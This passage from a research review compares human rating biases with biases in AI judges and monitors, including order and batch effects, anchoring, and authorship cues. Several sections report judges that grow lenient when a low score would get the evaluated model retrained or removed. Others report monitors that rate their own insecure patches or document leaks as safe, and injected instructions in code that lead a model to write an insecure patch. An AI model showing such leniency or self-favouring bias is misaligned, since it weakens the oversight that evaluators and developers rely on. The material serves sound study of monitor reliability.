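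0.36 × 0.12 / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 0.13.

So the success rate falls from 36 to 13 per cent even though the judge treats everyone fairly. Deserving cases that do not fit in the session move to the start of the next one and raise the rate there.

This explanation requires the judge to guess how long the next case will take, and Danziger and colleagues say the judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. Glöckner found a smaller decline even without foresight, because the original analysis dropped the last 5 per cent of observations in each session to avoid small samples. If a judge stops after a case that runs over time, the dropped cases are disproportionately long, and so disproportionately favourable. Altogether, he estimates that such artifacts account for a drop of 15 to 45 percentage points, which leaves part of the effect unexplained, including the high success rate at the start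 of the day.

In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed new data on 804 parole rulings from the same setting. Success fell from 60 per cent to around 30 in the raw data, a much weaker decline than in the 2011 study. The difference may be partly due to late cases, which the first study dropped and Meier and colleagues kept. The decline persisted when they compared only prisoners with lawyers, or only those without, and they found little evidence that it arose because judges aimed for a certain session length. Two of the four authors also worked on the original study, and a confidentiality agreement prevents them from sharing the data, so this is not an independent replication. A modest effect of position now looks more likely than not. The fall to nearly zero in the 2011 study was probably largely an artifact, and nobody has established that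 food or fatigue explains the rest.

Parole judges were more likely to grant a request when they had just granted one, which is the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found for asylum judges. Similar prisoners may have appeared together, which would explain the runs without one decision influencing the next. Still, the parole data are a reason not to assume that an earlier approval always makes a later one less likely.

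### How much of a rating is about the rater

In *Understanding the Latent Structure of Job Performance Ratings* (2000), Steven Scullen, Michael Mount and Maynard Goff estimated the combined influence of the rater on a rating, rather than any one of these effects. They used two sets of ratings, covering 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager, and the managers also rated themselves. Having two raters from each group let the researchers separate what raters agreed on from what was peculiar to one rater.

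Individual raters' peculiarities accounted for 62 per cent of the variance in one set and 53 per cent in the other. The managers' actual performance, general and specific together, accounted for 21 and 25 per cent. "Actual performance" here means what the raters agreed on, so a prejudice they all shared would count as performance. Even so, a single job rating appears to contain more information about the rater than about the person rated.

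For decades, companies used rater-error training to teach raters to recognize halo, leniency and similar faults in a set of scores. In 1980, John Bernardin and Earl Pence found that trained raters showed less halo and leniency than untrained raters but were also less accurate. The trained raters had learned to produce scores that looked right, which a rater can do without judging accurately. For example, a rater who knows that high correlations are suspicious can lower them by giving a good employee a few arbitrary low marks.

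In 1989, Kevin Murphy and William Balzer pooled studies that had measured both rater errors and accuracy. The average correlation between the two was close to zero, and more halo, where a rater's overall impression influences the score for each trait, sometimes went with greater accuracy. That makes sense if the traits really are related. A rater who relies on a correct overall impression may then be more accurate than one who judges each trait separately from little evidence. A reasonable spread of scores is therefore not evidence that a rater, human or model, is accurate.

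Frame-of-reference training teaches raters a shared standard and spends little time on errors. The instructor defines each dimension of performance and describes behaviour that deserves a high, middling or low score. Trainees then rate recorded examples, compare their scores with those of experts and discuss the differences. In a 1994 meta-analysis, David Woehr and Allen Huffcutt found that this training improved accuracy by about 0.83 standard deviations, more than any other single method. Rater-error training reduced halo and leniency somewhat but did less for accuracy. An updated meta-analysis by Sylvia Roch and colleagues in 2012 found a smaller gain from frame-of-reference training, of about 0.5 standard deviations.

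Developers can do something similar for AI judges by putting worked examples with trusted scores in the prompt. But the examples are also part of the context, and Parducci's model suggests that if they cover a narrow range, they could distort the scale they are meant to fix.

### What carries over to models

A language model does not get hungry or tired, so if fatigue explains the parole decisions, there is no reason to expect the same decline in an AI judge that starts each case in a new call. Halo, comparison with neighbouring items and avoidance of streaks could still occur when several items or criteria share a prompt, because they require only that the judge has access to other items or to its other verdicts. Experiments are needed to show whether models then err in the same direction as people, particularly since the human studies disagree about direction.

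Those experiments can be much better than the human ones. The argument about the parole judges has lasted so long because each prisoner appeared before one judge, once, in one position in the order. A researcher can have a model judge the same case in every position, so neither legal representation nor meal breaks can explain a difference between the verdicts. Xie and Alanwar did something similar by putting the same 2,000 items into different random batches. They could also change a model's earlier verdicts while leaving the earlier items alone, which separates the two explanations that Chen and colleagues could not separate.

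Few studies have yet compared human and model raters directly. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had twelve models from four providers score 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English, at least three times each. On the English essays, two trained human raters differed in average severity by about 1 per cent of the score range, while the harshest and most lenient models differed by 15 to 33 per cent. Eleven models will naturally have a wider gap between their extremes than two people, but the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much on a measure of spread that allows for this. The human raters had trained for the task and the models had only a written rubric, so training may explain part of the difference.

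The results for halo were less clear. An initial comparison suggested that the models showed at least as much of it as trained people, but when Sunkavalli compared them on the same essays and scoring system, there was no credible evidence that the models showed more. Asking for each criterion in a separate call halved the models' halo, but a human rater can't score each criterion without remembering the earlier marks.

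The mood experiments apply less easily to AI judges. Pointing out the room or the weather helped people because the cause of a mood is not obvious to the person in it. Schwarz and Clore similarly observe that emotions are usually about something in particular, and so are less likely to affect unrelated judgments. An AI judge can already read the angry email in its prompt, so the success of reminders with people is weak evidence that they would work on models.

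One large advantage of human raters is that they differ from one another. If 62 per cent of the variance in a job rating comes from the individual rater and 21 per cent from performance, averaging the scores of five raters with independent biases cuts the rater's part from 62 units to about 12, while the performance part stays at 21. Averaging five calls to one model reduces only its random variation, not its fixed biases. Sunkavalli found that one or two calls were enough to make most of the scores highly repeatable, yet the models were less accurate than a second trained human on the Portuguese essays and three of the four English tasks. If a school replaces twenty teachers with one model, a pupil is subject to the same set of errors in every class, whereas the teachers' differing errors would have partly cancelled over the pupil's years there.

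## Carry-over from earlier items and earlier verdicts

A program that grades 2,000 student answers can call an AI judge once per answer, or it can put 25 answers in each prompt and call the judge 80 times. Batching is much cheaper because the judge reads the instructions 80 times instead of 2,000. Xie and Alanwar cite a study by Pipal and colleagues in which batches of 25 to 100 items cut token costs by more than 80 per cent, while most current models lost less than 2 points of accuracy. But batching also puts the judge in much the same position as the asylum judges and loan officers, because it grades each answer with other answers and its own earlier grades in view.

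When a judge grades a batch, the text of the other items and its own earlier verdicts can both affect its verdict on an item. A weak answer may look better next to a worse one, and a run of failing verdicts may make the judge more or less likely to fail the next item.

### New batches, different decisions

Xie and Alanwar gave five open-weight judges, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, three tasks of 2,000 items each. The judges rated how harmful social media comments were, graded short science answers against a reference answer, and guessed a customer's star rating from the text of the review. Each rating also implied a decision, such as whether a comment was at least insulting or whether an answer was fully correct. The judges rated every item alone and also in batches of 25, with the items randomly split into batches three times.

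Xie and Alanwar found that moving items to new random batches changed 11 to 22 per cent of judges' decisions on harm and grading. Trivial prompt changes also alter some decisions, so they measured that effect by keeping the batches the same and either renaming the item labels or rewording the instruction. The larger of these two effects was 4.2 to 8.4 per cent of decisions, depending on the judge and task. New batches changed 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than that.

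One student wrote, "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance," which the human grader marked correct. Qwen3-4B also marked it correct when it read the answer alone, with a probability of 0.97. In two random batches it marked the answer partially correct, once with a probability that rounds to 1.00, and in a third batch it marked it correct, again at 1.00. A confident verdict can therefore depend on the batch, even though the prompt included the instruction, "Each answer is graded on its own."

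Batching barely changed accuracy, which Xie and Alanwar measured by AUROC. For the harm task, AUROC is the chance that a judge rates a random harmful comment above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The changes in AUROC ranged from −0.033 to +0.010. Gemma-4's AUROC on harm rose slightly, although the model flagged 49 per cent of comments when it read them alone and only 31 per cent in batches.

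Such a shift can affect some groups more than others. In an earlier run on 2,000 random comments, Gemma-4 flagged 58 per cent of the comments that targeted a race when given them one at a time and 35 per cent when given them in batches. GLM-4 flagged more of these comments in batches (55 per cent) than one at a time (49 per cent).

Larger models were somewhat less affected by batching. In four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, new batches changed 6 to 15 per cent of decisions. But within the Qwen3 family, increasing the size from 4 to 8 billion parameters cut the effect of renamed labels by about two thirds and did not change the effect of batching. Resistance to trivial rewording is therefore a poor guide to resistance to batching. None of these nine models is near the current frontier, and frontier models may behave differently.

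Smaller batches did not help much either. With five items in a prompt, 9 to 16 per cent of the judge's decisions differed from those it made on the same items alone, compared with 12 to 23 per cent with fifty items.

The star ratings were an exception, with new batches changing only 2.9 to 3.9 per cent of decisions. The task was easy for all five judges, with an AUROC of 0.96. The written rating still changed for 16 to 21 per cent of reviews, but mostly between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the four-star threshold. On harm and grading, verdicts that were uncertain when the judge saw the item alone flipped 14 to 38 per cent of the time, and confident ones flipped 6 to 21 per cent of the time. A developer who rechecks only the uncertain items would therefore miss many of the unstable ones.

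### Order, slot and membership

Xie and Alanwar separated the effects of an item's place in the list, which 24 other items share the prompt, and the order of those items by changing some of these factors and keeping the rest fixed. On harm, for example, entirely new batches changed 13.1 per cent of Qwen3-4B's decisions on average, and shuffling the same 25 comments within each batch changed 12.3 per cent. New neighbours therefore added only 0.8 percentage points to the effect of shuffling.

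The results were similar across judges. Of the variance that context added to the judges' underlying scores, the order of the neighbours accounted for 42 to 69 per cent and the slot for 9 to 32 per cent. Membership was harder to measure, but a follow-up that ran each batch in nine orders estimated its share at 11 to 22 per cent, and the effect was clearly above zero for every judge on both tasks. If a developer always grouped the same items together, shuffling them would still change decisions, and averaging over shuffles would not remove the whole effect.

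Xie and Alanwar found that decisions were most stable in the first of the slots they tested. When they kept an item in its slot and reordered most of its neighbours, 4.0 per cent of decisions changed in the first slot, compared with 9.9 to 11.8 per cent in the others. This fits the fact that tokens influence only later tokens, since the first item has no items before it and the first verdict has no verdicts before it.

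### Why a small influence flips many decisions

Xie and Alanwar use a model to explain how a context can change one decision in seven and leave AUROC almost unchanged. In the model, the judge gives each item a continuous underlying score and passes it if the score is above a threshold. Let Z and Z′ be an item's scores in two random batches, scaled to follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If D is the share of the variance that comes from the context, the correlation between Z and Z′ is 1 − D.

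The decision flips when the threshold lies between Z and Z′, so two things matter: how far apart the two scores are, and how many items lie near the threshold. The average gap between the scores is 2√(D/π). At the median, where half of the items pass, the normal curve has a height of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. For small D, the flip rate F is roughly the product of the two:

F ≈ 0.40 × 2√(D/π) ≈ √(2D) / π.

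If the context contributes 1 per cent of the variance, the average gap is 0.113 and F is 4.5 per cent. If it contributes 10 per cent, the gap is 0.357 and F is 14.2 per cent. The exact formula at the median, arccos(1 − D)/π, gives 4.5 and 14.4 per cent. Ten times the variance produces only about three times as many flips. Flips are therefore hard to eliminate, since cutting them to a third requires removing about nine tenths of the variance.

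Decisions flip less often as the threshold moves away from the median. At a threshold h standard deviations away, the flip rate is about e^(−h²/2) times the rate at the median. If 16 per cent of items pass, h is 1, and a context that accounts for 1 per cent of the variance flips about 2.7 per cent of decisions.

AUROC falls roughly in proportion to D, not to its square root. Suppose that half the items are truly harmful, that the judge would have an AUROC of 0.80 without any influence from context, and that the threshold lies midway between the two groups. A context that contributes 10 per cent of the variance within each group then lowers AUROC by only about 0.012, but flips about 12 per cent of decisions. Flips in opposite directions largely cancel in any measure of accuracy, but each one still affects an individual, such as a student whose answer loses its mark.

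The model assumes that context affects every item by a similar amount. This is unlikely to be exactly true, but the model was still quite good at predicting patterns it had not been fitted to. When Xie and Alanwar used it to predict the share of items that would get mixed decisions across six batches, the average error was 0.4 points. With fifteen batches, the model underestimated that share by 1.8 points, probably because some items are more sensitive to context than others.

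### Editing one channel at a time

To separate the two channels, Xie and Alanwar let a judge write verdicts on a batch of items and stopped it just before its verdict on a target item. They then changed part of the text and read the probabilities for the next token. They tested 200 targets per task, each in both the middle slot and the last slot. The table gives the range over five judges on harm and grading.

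| Edit | Target decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Earlier verdicts taken from another batch, neighbours' texts kept | 7–23% |
| Neighbours' texts taken from another batch, earlier verdicts kept | 9–26% |
| Both taken from another batch | 9–22% |
| The judge's own earlier verdicts, shuffled | 5–19% |
| Earlier verdicts replaced by those the judge gives the same neighbours alone | 2–12% |

Earlier items and earlier verdicts therefore both affect the judges' decisions, and neither clearly matters more. Replacing both always changed fewer decisions than the sum of the changes from replacing each separately, and often fewer than replacing just one. Replacing only one pairs a text with a verdict that belongs to another text. These mismatches left the judges less certain, so the separate figures probably overstate how much each affects decisions in an ordinary batch.

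Shuffling the eleven earlier verdicts changed up to 19 per cent of the judge's decisions, even though the number of negative verdicts stayed the same. The judge therefore doesn't just carry a compact internal state, such as a general leaning towards "no", that depends only on that number. It may give more weight to recent verdicts, use the verdicts on particular neighbours, or just react to verdicts that no longer fit their texts.

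The text channel can also cause carry-over on its own. Xie and Alanwar first noticed the effect in a closed model that moderates Chinese comments and returns a probability for each one without writing a list of verdicts. Processing comments in batches of 16 changed 9.2 and 10.7 per cent of the model's decisions on two test sets. Between two runs of identical batches, 1.7 and 1.5 per cent of decisions changed.

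### Long histories of "yes" and "no"

Earlier items also carry over when a program asks a judge about one item at a time in a single conversation. Temkit (2026) tested this in *AMEL* (short for "accumulated message effect on LLM judgments") with 84,088 calls to twelve models from five providers, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for production, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. They saw each of 63 test items either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with the answers already filled in. Those answers were 90 per cent "no", 90 per cent "yes" or an even split.

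The history changed a model's most common answer in 15.3 per cent of the combinations of model, item and history. The direction of the change needs care, because the paper's text and its formula disagree. The formula for the bias score is

B = P(r | history) − P(r | no history),

where r is "yes" after a mostly-"yes" history, and "no" after a mostly-"no" or a balanced one. A negative score after a mostly-"no" history therefore means that "no" became less likely, so the model moved away from the history. The average score was −0.054, which the paper presents as a shift of about five points towards the history and towards "no".

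The next table converts the scores into changes in the probability of "yes". The last column comes from Temkit's regression and covers the items he designed to be borderline.

| Earlier answers | Average score | Change in "yes", all items | Change in "yes", borderline items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11 points | +21 points |
| Half and half | −0.101 | +10 points | +16 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5 points | +4 points |

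According to the formula, every kind of history made "yes" more likely, and a mostly-"no" history had the largest effect. Other results in the paper support this reading. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected each of five borderline comments ten times out of ten when judging them alone, and approved each one ten times out of ten after a mostly-"no" history. Temkit gives these cases a score of −1 and correctly describes them as moving away from the history. In a separate test on code, Nano's probability of "yes" rose from 0.13 after either a mostly-"no" or a mostly-"yes" history.

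The headline average is hard to interpret because it combines scores for two target words. It seems to reflect both a general shift towards "yes" after any series of judgments and a contrast effect. "Yes" was about 6 points less likely after a mostly-"yes" history than after a mostly-"no" one. Temkit reports that models follow the history when it agrees with the right answer for an item and resist it otherwise, but a general shift towards "yes" would also produce that pattern.

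The shift towards "yes" may be partly reasonable. All the earlier answers were accurate, so a model that is too strict without examples could learn from them what counts as production-ready code. A long conversation alone produced a smaller shift. When Temkit replaced 50 earlier judgments with questions such as the capital of France, the shift on code fell from 30 to 5 points for Nano and from 45 to 18 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

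Across the twelve models, 50 earlier turns shifted verdicts about as much as five. Temkit did not test fewer than five, so the effect may reach its full size after a single turn. Llama was an exception in the test of token probabilities, where its probability of "yes" after a mostly-"yes" history rose by a further 0.13 between 5 and 50 turns.

Temkit also concludes that position does not matter, but this experiment cannot show whether it does. Five "no"-leaning turns gave average scores of −0.36 at the start of a 50-turn conversation, −0.39 at the end and −0.38 when spread throughout. The other 45 turns were balanced, and 50 balanced turns alone gave the same two models an average of about −0.38 on the same items, so the five turns may have had no effect in any position.

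The effect was larger on uncertain items, as it was in Xie and Alanwar's experiments. Temkit measured uncertainty by how often a model's answers to an item varied when the item appeared alone. The average score was −0.135 for the most uncertain items and −0.041 for items whose answers never varied.

The size of the overall effect is less certain than one would expect from the number of calls, because about 7 per cent of responses, most of them from two models, did not contain a clear "yes" or "no". Temkit reports an average effect of −0.17 standard deviations, but filling in the missing answers in the two most extreme ways moves it to −0.025 or −0.32. An effect of −0.025 is close to zero, but it would require all the missing answers to lean the same way.

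### Assimilation or contrast

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, found more direct evidence of contrast. They gave three judges the same 30 research proposals in 200 shuffled batches, and each judge accepted or rejected the proposals in turn. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0 per cent of proposals right after a rejection and 66.6 per cent right after an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 points (95 per cent interval 3.9 to 8.9).

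Part of this gap would appear even without carry-over. Every batch contained the same 30 proposals, so once a judge has accepted one, the other 29 include one fewer that it would accept. A judge that always accepted the same proposals would therefore show a gap of 1/29, or 3.4 points. Differences in leniency between batches shrink the gap, because they make acceptances cluster. Li and Ding fitted a statistical model that accounts for proposal quality and batch leniency, and the preceding acceptance still made the next one less likely for all three judges. For Gemini only the last verdict mattered, while for Claude Haiku 4.5 each of the last three did.

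These judges erred in the same direction as the asylum judges and baseball umpires, but other models have erred in the opposite direction. In experiments by Simhi and colleagues, a model that had just refused a request was likely to refuse the next one. Xie and Alanwar also cite work by Echterhoff and colleagues in which models carried earlier decisions forward in sequential tasks. No experiment has yet established what determines whether assimilation or contrast occurs, but there are several plausible explanations.

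Contrast could come from comparing the items themselves. In a test of search relevance, Nuo Chen and colleagues (2024) placed other documents before fixed ones, and the fixed ones were judged more strictly after high-quality documents. In Temkit's experiment, a history of mostly "no" verdicts was full of bad code and abusive comments, and a borderline item may look acceptable beside them. Parducci's range-frequency model predicts this kind of contrast in people.

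The judge might also be limiting how many items it approves. Funding panels rarely fund everything, so a model trained on text about them may have learned to give a mix of verdicts even when nobody has set a quota. If so, contrast should be stronger for grant proposals than for tasks like spotting errors in code, where nothing limits the number of passes.

Assimilation could come from language models' general tendency to continue a pattern, which should be strongest when the item gives little guidance or when successive items are alike. In experiments by Simhi and colleagues, carry-over did weaken when the topics changed.

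Like the court records, Temkit's and Li and Ding's data cannot separate the effect of earlier items from that of earlier verdicts. Xie and Alanwar's edits can, but their percentages combine changes in both directions, so they do not show whether the next verdict moved towards the earlier ones or away from them. Without measuring this on the judge in question, a developer cannot know whether a run of rejections raises or lowers the next item's chances.

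### An earlier score for the same item

A judge may also see an earlier verdict on the same item it is assessing. When a program asks a model to revise its work until a judge accepts it, the previous score can easily end up in the next prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such a score in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. Eight judges rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, in 192,000 attempted calls. Some prompts contained only the text and the rubric. Others added that the text was a revision, and a third kind also included an attempt number and a prior score drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99.

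Seven of the eight judges gave the same texts lower scores when the prompt included the prior score and attempt number. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points, GPT-4.1's by 0.41 and Llama-3.3-70B's by only 0.03. Sonnet's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. This is assimilation, because the verdicts moved towards the earlier one. The experiment tested only failing prior scores, so it does not show whether a high one would raise a verdict.

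Anchoring is the psychological term for an arbitrary number's influence on a later estimate, and it normally implies that a lower number will lower the estimate more. The evidence here is mixed. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 with no added information, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt also gave a prior score. Whether that prior score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference, as if the judge were responding only to the fact that the text had failed before. On a summary, however, each extra point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's new score by 0.27. The prompts with a prior score also included an attempt number, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the score.

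A judge that lowers its score in this experiment may be acting reasonably. The prior scores were random, but the prompt presented them as real, and a real failing score from a competent judge is some evidence that a text has problems. The lowered score is still a problem for the program that calls the judge, because a second verdict is valuable mainly for correcting the first, and it does that less well if the first has influenced it.

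Kapetanovic and colleagues measured this loss on 441 human-labelled messages from a commercial system that checks marketing campaigns against its rules. An older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 22 per cent of these errors when given only the message, but 11 per cent when the prompt also included the wrong label and a note that this was a revision. The researchers then attached a random wrong label to the 219 messages that the older model had classified correctly. GPT-4.1's accuracy on them fell from 76 to 68 per cent.

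They also tried two changes to the prompt. On the marketing messages, telling the judge to disregard earlier scores and labels removed the loss of accuracy. On the summary, a similar instruction stopped the size of the prior score from mattering, but the total drop was 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without it. Asking the judge to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63 points. Wilson and Brekke's survey found similarly uneven results when experimenters warned people about a bias. Leaving the old score out of the prompt avoids the problem, as does starting each item in a fresh context.

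A judge can also anchor on what it has just written about the same item. In many training programs, the judge writes a critique before its verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with giving the verdict first and with giving no critique, using judges that supplied rewards for training small models. Giving the verdict first produced the best trained model in 12 of 16 comparisons, and its advantage was clearest when the judge was the small Qwen2.5-3B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's inaccurate critique can anchor the verdict that follows. Giving the verdict first also made judges more likely to say that an answer met a criterion, so they accepted more good answers but also more bad ones.

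## Cues about consequences, authorship and other judges' opinions

A judge's prompt often includes information that is not part of the item being judged, such as what a low score will do to the item's author, who wrote it, or what another reviewer thought. A program can add or remove these cues without changing the item. A threat to retrain the author is not evidence of whether an answer is harmful, so a verdict that changes because of the threat is contaminated. An expert's opinion may be quite informative, so a verdict that changes in response to it is harder to interpret.

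### Consequences for the model under evaluation

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges score a response more leniently when a low score would have bad consequences for the model that wrote it. They used a fixed set of 1,520 responses to prompts from HarmBench and WildGuard, which cover harmful requests, and MT-Bench, which covers general questions. The set was split equally among safe answers, refusals, overtly harmful responses and borderline ones, such as an explanation of which household chemicals react dangerously that included no warning.

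Three judges labelled every response safe or unsafe under four system prompts, for a total of 18,240 judgments. The baseline prompt was "You are a helpful AI assistant." The other three prompts each added one statement, either that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, that such models would be permanently removed from service, or that models with high scores would be deployed to millions of users. The table gives the percentage of borderline responses that each judge labelled unsafe.

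| Benchmark and judge | Baseline | Retraining | Removal | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| HarmBench, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| HarmBench, DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 31.3 |
| WildGuard, Qwen2.5-72B | 41.3 | 41.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| WildGuard, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 34.9 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 37.2 |
| WildGuard, DeepSeek-V3 | 43.3 | 40.7 | 40.0 | 39.3 |

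The largest drop on these two benchmarks, from 33.1 to 23.3 per cent, is about 15 of 150 responses. Averaged over all four types of response, the share the judges flagged fell by 2.2 to 3.5 points. That is not a large effect for a change of system prompt. In *SLMJury* (2026), a prompt telling the small model Llama-3.1-8B to be lenient cut its accuracy by about 10 per cent, although such prompts barely affected the best judges in that study.

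Some of the leniency was an improvement. Qwen wrongly flagged 10.0 per cent of the safe HarmBench answers at baseline and 7.3 per cent under each of the other prompts. But the share of overtly harmful answers it flagged also fell, from 96 per cent to 92 per cent under the threat of removal.

Gupta and colleagues argue that the leniency is systematic because 58 of 72 combinations of judge, benchmark, response type and framing had a shift of zero or below, which would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand. Their full results show 56 such combinations, of which 46 shifted towards leniency and 10 did not change. The other 16 shifted towards strictness. The unchanged combinations are not evidence of leniency, and six of them involve refusals that Qwen never flagged in the first place, so it could not have become more lenient.

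Without the unchanged cases, 46 of 62 combinations are lenient, but the combinations are not independent because the three framings share one baseline. A judge that happened to be harsh in its baseline run would look lenient under all three. Averaging over the framings leaves 24 comparisons, of which 17 are lenient, 5 strict and 2 unchanged. The chance of a split at least that lopsided is about 0.8 per cent, though this treats the three judges as independent when they read the same responses. The evidence for leniency is fairly good on HarmBench, where 11 of the 12 comparisons are lenient and none is strict, but close to absent on WildGuard, where the split is 6 to 5.

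### Why a promise of deployment also produced leniency

Stakes can be a good reason to change a decision, even when they are no evidence about the item. A judge that wants to minimise expected cost should flag a response when its probability of being harmful exceeds

F / (F + M),

where F is the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. With equal costs the threshold is 0.5. If a false alarm would permanently remove a good model, and this is twice as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 0.67 and leniency makes sense. If approval would put the model in front of millions of people, M goes up, the threshold falls and the judge should be stricter.

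Gupta and colleagues predicted strictness under the deployment prompt for this kind of reason and found the reverse. They suggest that training on human approval has left models inclined to avoid conflict whenever an evaluation looks important. A simpler possibility is that the judges favoured the evaluated model's interests. A low score hurts that model in all three framings, since under the deployment prompt it loses its chance of release, so such judges would be lenient every time. Or the consequences may not have mattered at all. Each of the three prompts added a passage headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT", and no control prompt added a similar passage that didn't mention consequences. The average shift was −3.0 points for retraining, −2.6 for removal and −3.0 for deployment, so neither the severity of the outcome nor its direction made much difference. I would expect that if the judges were reacting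 mostly to the extra text.

If the deployment prompt made the judge lean towards "safe" in general, the judge should also have flagged fewer of the overtly harmful HarmBench responses. DeepSeek-R1-32B flagged 73.5 per cent of them at baseline, which seems to leave plenty of room for change, and 74.0 per cent under the deployment prompt. This is some evidence against a single state that affects every item, but those verdicts may all have been too far from the threshold to change. The cue was also present in every call, so the experiment cannot show whether its effect would continue after the cue was removed.

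### The missing mentions in the written reasoning

DeepSeek-R1-32B writes out its reasoning before its verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched that reasoning for phrases such as "retrain", "decommission" and "millions of users" and report no match in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that the framing changes verdicts without leaving a trace a reader could find.

A keyword search misses paraphrases, as the paper acknowledges, but the bigger problem is that this search found no matches at all. The keyword list also includes "production", "permanently" and "consequence", and a model discussing drug production or the legal consequences of fraud would use those words whether or not it was thinking about its instructions. Thousands of passages about harmful requests should have produced at least a few accidental matches. The search may have found none because it never received the reasoning text. The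 paper's result tables also account for only about 3,460 of the 4,560 judgments. Planting a known mention and checking that the search finds it would take minutes. Without such a check, the result is weak evidence that the influence was hidden.

### Actions that a monitor has just taken

Coding agents often review their own work, and asking for the review in the same conversation saves compute because the model has already processed the text. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects the verdict. They had ten models rate the same actions in a new context, where the action appeared in the user's message, and again where it appeared in the model's own turn.

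In one test, GPT-5 wrote patches for software bugs and rated whether they were correct. When it read its patches in a new context, it rated a working patch higher than a broken one 99 per cent of the time (an AUROC of 0.99). The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared in GPT-5's previous turn, and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in a single turn. It fell mostly because GPT-5 gave broken patches higher ratings.

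The effect was sometimes much larger. In one setting, hidden instructions in the code led a model to write an insecure patch, and the model was five times as likely to approve that patch when it was presented as the model's own work. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but at 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

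Developers could easily miss this bias because they usually test monitors on a fixed set of transcripts from other models or people. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on GPT-5's patches even when the prompt presented them as Sonnet's own earlier output. A developer who saw only that result would conclude that the format was harmless and might set an alarm threshold that fails once the monitor reads its own actions. Khullar and colleagues did find some bias on other models' outputs, particularly in phishing and scam scenarios, so such tests will not always miss it.

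Information about authorship made it harder here to tell good patches from bad ones. This fits the earlier definition of contamination, since the same action gets a different verdict in a context that adds nothing about its quality. Authorship could be legitimate evidence, because a model may know why it made a choice and a strong programmer has some reason to trust its own code, but useful evidence should have made the patches easier to tell apart.

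The bias seems to need both an action that the model really wrote and a conversation that presents it as the model's own. Starting a new context removed the bias, so it is not simply a permanent preference for text in the model's own style. Khullar and colleagues compare it to commitment in people, who defend a choice because they made it. Their experiments did not look inside the models, so the effect could come from a carried state or from a fresh inference each time from the layout of the conversation. The tasks were also short and simple, so it is unclear how much the bias matters when an agent works for many hours.

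### Being told who the author is

Khullar and colleagues found that merely stating authorship had little effect. When prompts attributed an insecure patch to the judge itself, to another model or to nobody, the average ratings were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict this. To avoid a recognisable writing style, the researchers asked ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7. Each judge was later shown labelled pairs, one selection its own and one from another model, that it had rated about equally without labels. Calling a selection "your own" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its score by 0.43 points on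 average, and it made no difference whether the label was true.

The two results are similar relative to their scales. A shift of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7 per cent of the range, and half a point on a ten-point scale is about 5 per cent. Labels probably have a small effect, much smaller than the swings Khullar and colleagues found when a model rated an action that appeared in its own turn.

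The direction of the effect varied between judges. Six of the ten raised scores for "your own" and lowered them for "another language model", compared with their ratings without labels. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for "your own", and GPT-5.5 only lowered them for "another language model". When Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals, the "your own" label raised ratings for novelty and excitement but slightly lowered them for feasibility. The label may lead judges to form different expectations about different qualities, which would be a local inference. General approval alone would not explain the mixed ratings.

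### Self-preference without a label

A judge may also favour its own answers when nothing in the prompt identifies them as its own. This bias comes from the answer's wording, so it is not contamination in the sense used here, and judging the answer in a new context will not remove it.

The difficulty in measuring self-preference is that a good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold quality constant. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10. Yang and colleagues then paired answers whose average scores were within 0.25 points and calculated

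β = ρ − ρ₀.

ρ is the share of pairs in which a judge picks its own answer over another model's both when its answer is shown first and when it is shown second. The baseline ρ₀ is the share in which the judge picks a designated answer in both orders when it wrote neither.

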